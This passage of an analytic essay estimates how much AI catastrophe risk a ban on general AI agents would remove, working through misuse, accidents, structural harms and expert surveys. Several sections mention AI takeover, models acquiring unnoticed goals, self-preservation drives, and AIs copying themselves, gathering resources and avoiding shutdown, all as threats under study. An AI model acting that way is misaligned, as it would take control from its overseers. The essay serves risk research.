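| Seizures of power | General agents in place of officials and soldiers | 0.5 | 0.9 | 20% |
| All misuse | | 0.2 | 0.7 | 100% |

The totals are weighted averages, rounded from 0.225 and 0.685. They would be 0.1 and 0.6 for someone who worries only about engineered pandemics, and 0.5 and 0.9 for someone who worries only about coups. If only human extinction counts, seizures of power are mostly excluded, because a dictator needs people to rule, and the totals fall to about 0.16 and 0.63.

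### Accidents

The accident most likely to end civilisation is probably an unintended nuclear war, which could happen without general AI. Warning systems that classify radar returns are narrow, and so is software that tracks submarines. Such tracking could make a country fear losing its missiles in a first strike and launch early. Samuel Martin lists automated systems that miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence among the causes of war, which he considers the most serious danger arising from human decisions. The ratings in his overview are based on intuition, but the mechanism is clear enough, and the false alarm of 1983 nearly led to such a war without any AI.

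General agents could make such a war more likely by taking over more of the chain of command. An army might use one to combine reports from many sources, recommend a response and pass on the orders. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent's failures can do more harm than a chatbot's because people have fewer chances to step in. They also say that no combination of current methods makes AI reliable enough for critical uses. If an army couldn't have such an agent, it might keep its officers in those jobs, and the regime would then prevent the accident. Or it might connect several narrow systems and get much the same result.

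Infrastructure and finance are similar, except that agents probably matter more. Narrow software has been used to run power grids and trade shares for decades, and it has failed badly. In May 2010, automated trading contributed to a crash in which American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss the same day. Different narrow programs tend to fail in different ways, but Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may all fail together. If most electricity companies in a country relied on copies of one model, a single unusual input could affect all of them at once, and some of the engineers who used to run the grid by hand might have left.

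AI Impacts adds a less familiar kind of accident, in which AI labour speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies and somebody could then cause a disaster by mistakenly using one. This could happen with narrow research tools, but general agents would probably produce far more such inventions.

The value for accidents is also low because damage by an agent pursuing the wrong aim counts as misalignment. Narrow systems produce many of the remaining failures.

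The range of 0.1 to 0.4 comes from a rough split that assumes 70% of catastrophic accident risk is military and 30% comes from everything else. If general agents were necessary for 5% of the military part and 20% of the rest, the dependence would be about 0.1. If they were necessary for 25% and 75%, it would be 0.4. The value is low mainly because the military share is large. Counting recoverable disasters, such as a power grid failure that kills many people without ending civilisation, would shrink that share and move the value closer to 0.4, or even above it.

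### Racing, lost jobs and concentrated power

Structural risks don't require any AI system to go wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes this point about what it calls systemic risks, such as concentrated power, mass unemployment and growing dependence on AI. Making AI safer and more obedient would therefore not remove them. A ban on general agents might, but only where they arise through mechanisms that need broadly capable AI.

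The first of these mechanisms is racing between developers. Saeri and colleagues defined it for their experts as companies or states developing and deploying AI quickly to gain an advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Most of the money and power at stake in the current race would come from general agents that can do nearly any job, and a ban that everyone obeyed would remove that incentive. Samuel Martin also suggests that competition over advanced AI could make a conflict between great powers seem all-or-nothing, since whoever wins might stay ahead permanently. A lead in drone software looks more like an ordinary military advantage.

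Some structural risk would remain under a narrow-only regime. Countries would still race to build narrow AI weapons, perhaps harder than before, and might deploy them before testing them properly.

The second mechanism is the replacement of human labour, which is central to the "gradual disempowerment" argument. Governments, companies and armies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers, customers and political supporters. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can do well while paying less attention to what people want. People are then less able to resist further changes, since strikes and tax revolts achieve little when institutions no longer depend on people's labour or taxes.

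Gradual disempowerment depends on breadth more than any other structural risk does. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories, and later to offices, because the farm machines couldn't do those jobs. A general agent could also do the jobs that displaced workers move to, which a narrow system couldn't. Separate narrow systems for driving, translation, bookkeeping and customer service could together take over a large share of today's jobs, but gradual disempowerment requires institutions to stop needing people almost entirely. If narrow systems did half of all work, the people who did the other half would still pay taxes and could still bring the economy to a halt by stopping work.

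This reasoning is weaker over a long period. Building a new narrow system for each occupation is expensive now, but developers have decades to do it. Someone who expects narrow systems to cover nearly all work by 2100 should rate the argument as much less dependent on a general agent than someone looking only twenty years ahead. Chatbots also complicate the reasoning. One accountant with a good chatbot might replace four others and keep some bargaining power, but less than the five had together.

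Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In one of Samuel Martin's scenarios, a company turns its early lead in AI into lasting control of its market and then of politics. With general agents, it could expand into almost any industry without hiring people who know that industry, and its rivals' experience would give them little advantage. With narrow AI, it would have to build or buy a new system for each field. But large technology companies have gained great influence without general agents, so banning such agents would not remove this risk completely.

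Some slower harms hardly need agents. Feeds that rank posts can weaken people's shared sense of what is true, and chatbots can make people less able to think for themselves. A narrow-only regime would allow both. Samuel Martin considers this kind of social decay plausible but sees no obvious path from most of it to an existential catastrophe, so it should probably get little weight in the total.

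A range of 0.2 to 0.8 covers these mechanisms. The low value fits someone who expects many narrow systems and chatbots to gradually take away people's influence, and who thinks countries would race over whatever AI the law allows. The high value fits someone who thinks people keep their influence as long as institutions need them. The second view seems more convincing for the next few decades, because the low value requires narrow systems to replace people in nearly every role.

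### Keeping general systems that do not act

The values so far assume that chatbots stay legal. They would change under a ban on all general models, or if developers made non-agentic systems much more capable than today's chatbots.

Yoshua Bengio has proposed the best-known system of that kind, a general but non-agentic "Scientist AI". It would explain observations and estimate how likely things are, but it would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. It is meant to keep much of the scientific benefit of advanced AI without the danger of a system that pursues its own goals.

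A ban on all general models would affect misuse most. Attackers would lose chatbots' advice and have to rely on their own training and specialised tools. The range for biological weapons might rise from 0.1–0.6 to 0.5–0.8, and the range for persuasion to 0.6–0.9. With the same weights as before, the range for all misuse would become 0.45–0.8.

An extremely capable Scientist AI would have the opposite effect, because it might answer an attacker's questions so well that an agent would add little. If that lowered the range for biological weapons to 0.05–0.4 and the range for cyberattacks to 0.3–0.8, the range for all misuse would be about 0.2–0.6. The low end barely changes because it is already based on the assumption that advice is enough. Good safeguards could stop the system from answering such questions. The pandemic forecasters expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk, but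 that reduction would not be due to the ban on agents.

Structural risk would change less. People would still have to carry out the system's recommendations, so they would keep some influence. But officials and managers might come to follow its advice without question, and would then hold power only in name. Accident risk would change little, because most of it comes from narrow systems anyway.

Misalignment is an awkward case because a Scientist AI might acquire aims during training that its developers failed to notice. Deliberately turning it into an agent would break the ban, but this would not, because the developers would honestly believe they had built a system without goals. The dependence would still be 1, since such a system would be a general agent. But the ban would not have prevented it, so the fraction of misalignment risk that the ban removes might be 0.9 instead of 1.

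The table gives the range for each rule. Every figure in it is a judgement.

| Source | Ban on all general models | Ban on general agents (the narrow-only regime) | Ban on general agents, with a very capable Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 1 | 1 | 0.9–1 |
| Misuse | 0.45–0.8 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Accident | 0.15–0.45 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Structural risk | 0.3–0.85 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–0.7 |

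If a hypothetical person puts the total risk at 10% and assigns half of it to misalignment, the narrow-only regime would cover 59–84% of the risk. A ban on all general models would cover 67–87%, and the regime with a very capable Scientist AI would cover 54–80%.

A low value for one category can be combined with a high value for another. Someone could think that a chatbot and a few open-source tools are enough for a biological attack, but that only general agents could make a whole workforce unnecessary. That person would use 0.2 for misuse and 0.8 for structural risk. Using all the low values means assuming that people can nearly always find a substitute for a general agent, which is hard to reconcile with the effort companies are putting into building such agents.

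## How far does the covered share move with one's view of where the risk comes from?

Given the dependence values, a covered share can be calculated for any division of the risk among the four sources. The table shows the covered share for four divisions, each close to a view that some people hold. Hardly anyone has published a complete division, so the source shares are invented round numbers and the results are illustrative.

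| View | Misalignment | Misuse | Accident | Structural risk | Covered share, low dependence | Covered share, high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover-centred | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 88% | 95% |
| Mixed | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 59% | 84% |
| Misuse-centred | 15% | 60% | 10% | 15% | 31% | 73% |
| Structural | 20% | 15% | 10% | 55% | 35% | 79% |

The covered share depends much more on where the risk comes from if chatbots and narrow tools are good substitutes for general agents. Switching from the takeover-centred view to the misuse-centred one lowers the share by 57 percentage points with the low dependence values, which assume good substitutes, and by 22 points with the high ones.

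The ranges also overlap. Someone who mainly fears misuse but thinks most misuse needs agents should expect a narrow-only regime to cover 73% of the risk. Someone who attributes half the risk to misalignment but thinks substitutes are easy to find should expect it to cover 59%.

### Who holds each view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known proponent of the takeover-centred view. Grey and Segerie list his probability of catastrophe as above 95%. The institute's treaty drafters hold a similar view, since they expect humanity to survive most other AI disasters. Growiec and Prettner write that superintelligent AI is "broadly agreed to be the prime contributor" to p(doom), slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe. The other three views suggest that agreement is less broad.

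Dario Amodei's view is mixed. His estimate of 10–25%, from an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), combines the risk of the model itself going wrong with the risk of something going wrong with people, organisations and nation states. The estimate also appears in that paper's list, taken from Wikipedia, of probabilities of extinction from losing control of superintelligence. Amodei's number includes intentional misuse, according to a note on the list, but a reader who skipped the note would think he held the takeover-centred view.

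Amodei's more recent statements are just as broad. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his January 2026 essay warns of mass job losses and of AI with the power of a nation state. It also reports that biology worries him most, so his misuse share may well be above 20%. But in the essay itself, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says his concerns for civilisation start with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Narrow tools could not replace such a system, though a very capable chatbot might for some purposes. The high dependence values therefore probably suit him better than the low ones. Paul Christiano's 2023 estimate, with 48% of the risk from takeover, also fits the mixed view.

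The misuse-centred view is harder to match to a published breakdown of risk by source. The sceptical forecasters in the 2023 study come closest. They attributed 53% of extinction risk to misuse, and up to 67% when less severe outcomes are included. Alex Turner, one of the interviewed safety researchers, expected AI to take over only if a person told it to. The Delphi experts also leaned towards misuse when they picked their top concerns. Saeri and colleagues report that disinformation ranked third, at 22.1%, behind weapons and power centralization, but these picks are not probability estimates.

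Some academics defend the structural view, and at least one researcher has put numbers on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, introduced the argument of that name, which does not depend on hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives about a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out. He gives another 50% to a slower process in which people gradually hand the Earth over to AGI, automated industries grow until they no longer need humans, and pollution, exhausted resources or war kill everyone by 2050.

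Critch's total is therefore 85%, and the slow process makes up 59% of that. The two parts don't overlap, because he counts any case that begins with a loss of control under the 35%, even if automated industry causes the deaths. With the dependence range for structural risk, the regime would cover 53–88% of his total. His wording suggests a higher figure, because he describes people ceding control to AGI after it exists, and a world that obeyed the regime would have no AGI agents.

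### Which number matters most

Under each view, the covered share is sensitive to different inputs. The next table shows how many percentage points each source adds to that share when its dependence goes from low to high.

| View | Misuse | Accident | Structural risk | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover-centred | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Mixed | 10 | 3 | 12 | 25 |
| Misuse-centred | 30 | 3 | 9 | 42 |
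| Structural | 7.5 | 3 | 33 | 43.5 |

On the takeover-centred view, the debates about biology, hacking and jobs have little effect on the covered share. The dependence of 1 for misalignment, the one value that seemed safe to assume, matters more. If a ban removed only 90% of misalignment risk, perhaps because developers built an agent without realising it, the covered share would fall by 8.5 points, more than the other three values can move it together.

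In the misuse-centred view, biological weapons account for half of the 30 points, so the covered share depends mainly on whether attackers need an agent or only advice. In the structural view, it depends almost entirely on whether many narrow systems could together make people unnecessary.

These two questions are separate, and the answers can change how the views rank by covered share. Suppose someone thinks attackers need only advice but that replacing a whole workforce takes general agents (0.2 for misuse, 0.8 for structural risk, and 0.25 for accidents). The covered share is about 42% on the misuse-centred view and 70% on the structural one. If the values for misuse and structural risk are instead 0.7 and 0.2, the shares are about 63% and 44%. On the mixed view, the share is 71–73% in both cases because the two changes nearly cancel.

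### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Of the 111 who took part, two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and about ten were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

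| Statement | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
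| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the others, and Field calls this cluster of beliefs the "controllable tool" view. The last two statements belong to the "uncontrollable agent" view. Some respondents held beliefs from both views: 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

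On average, safety researchers were only slightly more likely than people in the other professions to expect AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. They differed far more on whether people could simply switch it off. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether people can control AI, and less about whether it will have drives of its own.

Field's results limit the share of risk that respondents could attribute to each source, but they don't give the shares themselves, because he didn't ask for probabilities. Anyone who believes that future AI will have no goals, and that people can always turn it off, has to attribute only a small share of the risk they see to misalignment and the rest to people, faulty systems or institutions. Some respondents named such sources when Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said the pressing danger was "evil corporations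 using AI in unethical ways". Another objected to the idea that the risk "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the subject. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the argument that it would be useful for AI systems with very different final goals to stay switched on and gain resources. Of those who knew it, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest.

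This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI agents have more reason to read about them. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random, and opinions barely changed after reading. One passage is not much information, but a larger change would have been likely if ignorance were the main obstacle.

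The response rate was about 10%, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer. Only 87 people got past the reading passage to the last third of the survey. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, so two or three unusual people could noticeably change the averages. The survey is better evidence that these beliefs go together than of how many experts hold them.

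### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a detailed argument that supports respondents who feared slow structural harms. It distinguishes two ways that AI could end civilisation. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has one main cause, such as a superintelligent AI that takes over computers, factories and power grids to pursue its goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller, survivable harms together weaken institutions until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

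Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch everyone. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe any official source can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

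In a sturdier world, the same cyberattack would have caused severe but temporary harm. The argument for a large structural share is therefore that the final shock is blamed for damage caused mostly by existing weakness. Kasirzadeh also quotes Toby Ord's statement that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be a single decisive moment. Estimates that use this definition may leave out slow collapses and so understate the structural share.

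Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. The scenario is therefore convincing as a global disaster, but less so as an existential one.

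Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues, which is that their feedback loops only ever make things worse. Jedlička argues that real societies notice what is happening to them and push back through protest movements, elections and new laws, so a slow decline has many chances to stop or reverse. If such resistance halved the structural risk and left the other risks unchanged, the covered share on the structural view would go from 35–79% to 41–78%. The total risk would fall by more than a quarter, so the objection affects the total risk more than the share a ban would cover.

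Jedlička also thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could provoke serious social conflict before anyone builds it. A narrow-only regime that everyone obeyed and expected to last would presumably reduce that conflict, which is a reason to choose a higher dependence for structural risk.

Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't determine the dependence value. Narrow systems can recommend posts, recognise faces and trade shares. The job losses are harder to produce without general agents, because in her scenario AI also does the new jobs that were supposed to replace the old ones. If the collapse requires all of these pressures at once, removing the job losses prevents it, and the dependence is close to 1. If any few of them are enough, a world without general agents might collapse anyway, perhaps a decade later. Her description, in which harms add up until they cause a collapse, is closer to the second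 case.

The covered share depends less on whether a collapse like this counts as structural risk or, because a cyberattack set it off, as misuse. Moving all 55% of the structural share to misuse would leave the low covered share at 35% and reduce the high one from 79% to 73%.

### A large share of a small risk

The covered share does not measure how large the risk is. In the 2023 study, the concerned group ended with a median total of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%. Covering 90% of the first total would remove 18 percentage points, while covering 30% of the second would remove about 0.04. The first reduction is 500 times the second, although the covered share is only three times as large.

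The next table applies the same arithmetic to some of the totals already mentioned. Matching each total to one of the four views is a guess, except for Critch, who published both parts of his total.

| Whose total | Total | Division used | Points removed | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | 85% | His own | 45–75 | 10–40 |
| Amodei (upper figure) | 25% | Mixed | 15–21 | 4–10 |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% | Takeover-centred | 17.5–19 | 1–2.5 |
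| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | Misuse-centred | 0.04–0.09 | 0.03–0.08 |

Even after a ban, the concerned group would estimate the risk to be at least nine times what the sceptics estimate today. The two groups could therefore agree on the covered share and still disagree about whether the ban was worthwhile.

Estimates of the total risk vary far more than estimates of the covered share. The totals in Grey and Segerie's list run from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a factor of about ten thousand. The covered shares in the first table differ by a factor of three. The absolute amount of risk a ban would remove therefore depends more on which total one accepts than on which share.

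The total is also often the less considered number. Geoffrey Hinton has given both 50% and 10–20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### Why high totals tend to go with takeover

The most worried people can be expected to hold the takeover-centred view, because a takeover is easier to consider nearly certain than a misuse catastrophe. Misuse requires somebody who wants a catastrophe, has the means to carry it out and gets past everyone trying to stop them. People who expect a takeover think it would happen without anyone intending harm if companies built very capable agents, as they are trying to do, before anyone knew how to give those agents the right aims. A probability as high as Yampolskiy's makes sense only for something that happens by default. Critch can combine a very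 high total with a structural view because the slow process he describes would also happen by default.

The best evidence for the link is the 2023 study, where the groups disagreed far more about AI intentionally causing extinction than about people using AI to do so. Other forecasts by the concerned group fit the pattern. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, and has robust theory explaining why. If someone built one by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of existential risk from 25% to 8%. Several explained that they cared mainly that somebody would have understood a language model well enough to guarantee anything about it, and didn't care much about the violence.

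The sceptics' forecasts would fall most if AI development slowed. If corporate AI investment dropped to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, their median would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%.

This evidence comes from only 22 people. Staff at Open Philanthropy and other people in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants, who may share a view of takeover because they read and discuss the same things. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that people within each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely. No published survey seems to report whether the people who give higher total risk estimates also attribute a larger share of that risk to misalignment.

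If the link is real, it affects any survey that pools people's risk estimates before calculating a share, because respondents with high totals then count for more. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of AI researchers' answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The most worried twentieth of respondents therefore contributed at least 3.5 percentage points of that mean, while the less worried half contributed at most 2.5. If that twentieth mostly feared takeover and the less worried half mostly feared misuse, the pooled covered share would reflect the views of the twentieth more than those of the half, despite the half having ten times as many people.

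### One belief behind both numbers

A high estimate of total risk and a high covered share may both come from one earlier belief, that very capable AI systems will have aims of their own and that people won't be able to stop them. If so, the size of the risk and the share of it that a ban would cover are not two separate arguments for the ban.

Three hypothetical people disagree only about misalignment. They all put the combined risk from misuse, accidents and structural causes at 2 points, and think a quarter of that risk depends on general agents.

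| Risk from misalignment | Total risk | Covered share | Points removed | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 40% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4% | 62.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 20% | 92.5% | 18.5 | 1.5 |

A single belief, the third person's view of agents, raises the total risk from 2.5% to 20% and the covered share from 40% to 92.5%. If that view were wrong, both numbers would fall. All three people put the risk remaining after a ban at 1.5%.

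Real disagreements can span several sources of risk. The concerned group's median for extinction through misuse was 18 times the sceptics'. A belief about agents with their own aims can't explain that, so something more general must separate the two groups. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Attitudes like these would raise or lower the estimates for every source, though probably most for misalignment, which has the least historical evidence.

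The belief may be true even though both numbers come from it. If there are good reasons to expect agents that nobody can control, then the risk is high and a ban would remove most of it. But the belief should count only once, and evidence about it should change both numbers.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked how estimates of existential risk would change if METR, or a similar evaluation group, concluded by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If the whole increase came from misalignment, a sceptic who had attributed a quarter of the risk to misalignment would now attribute about 93% to it, moving from the misuse-centred view to the takeover-centred one. If no such evidence appeared by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall only from 25% to about 23%.
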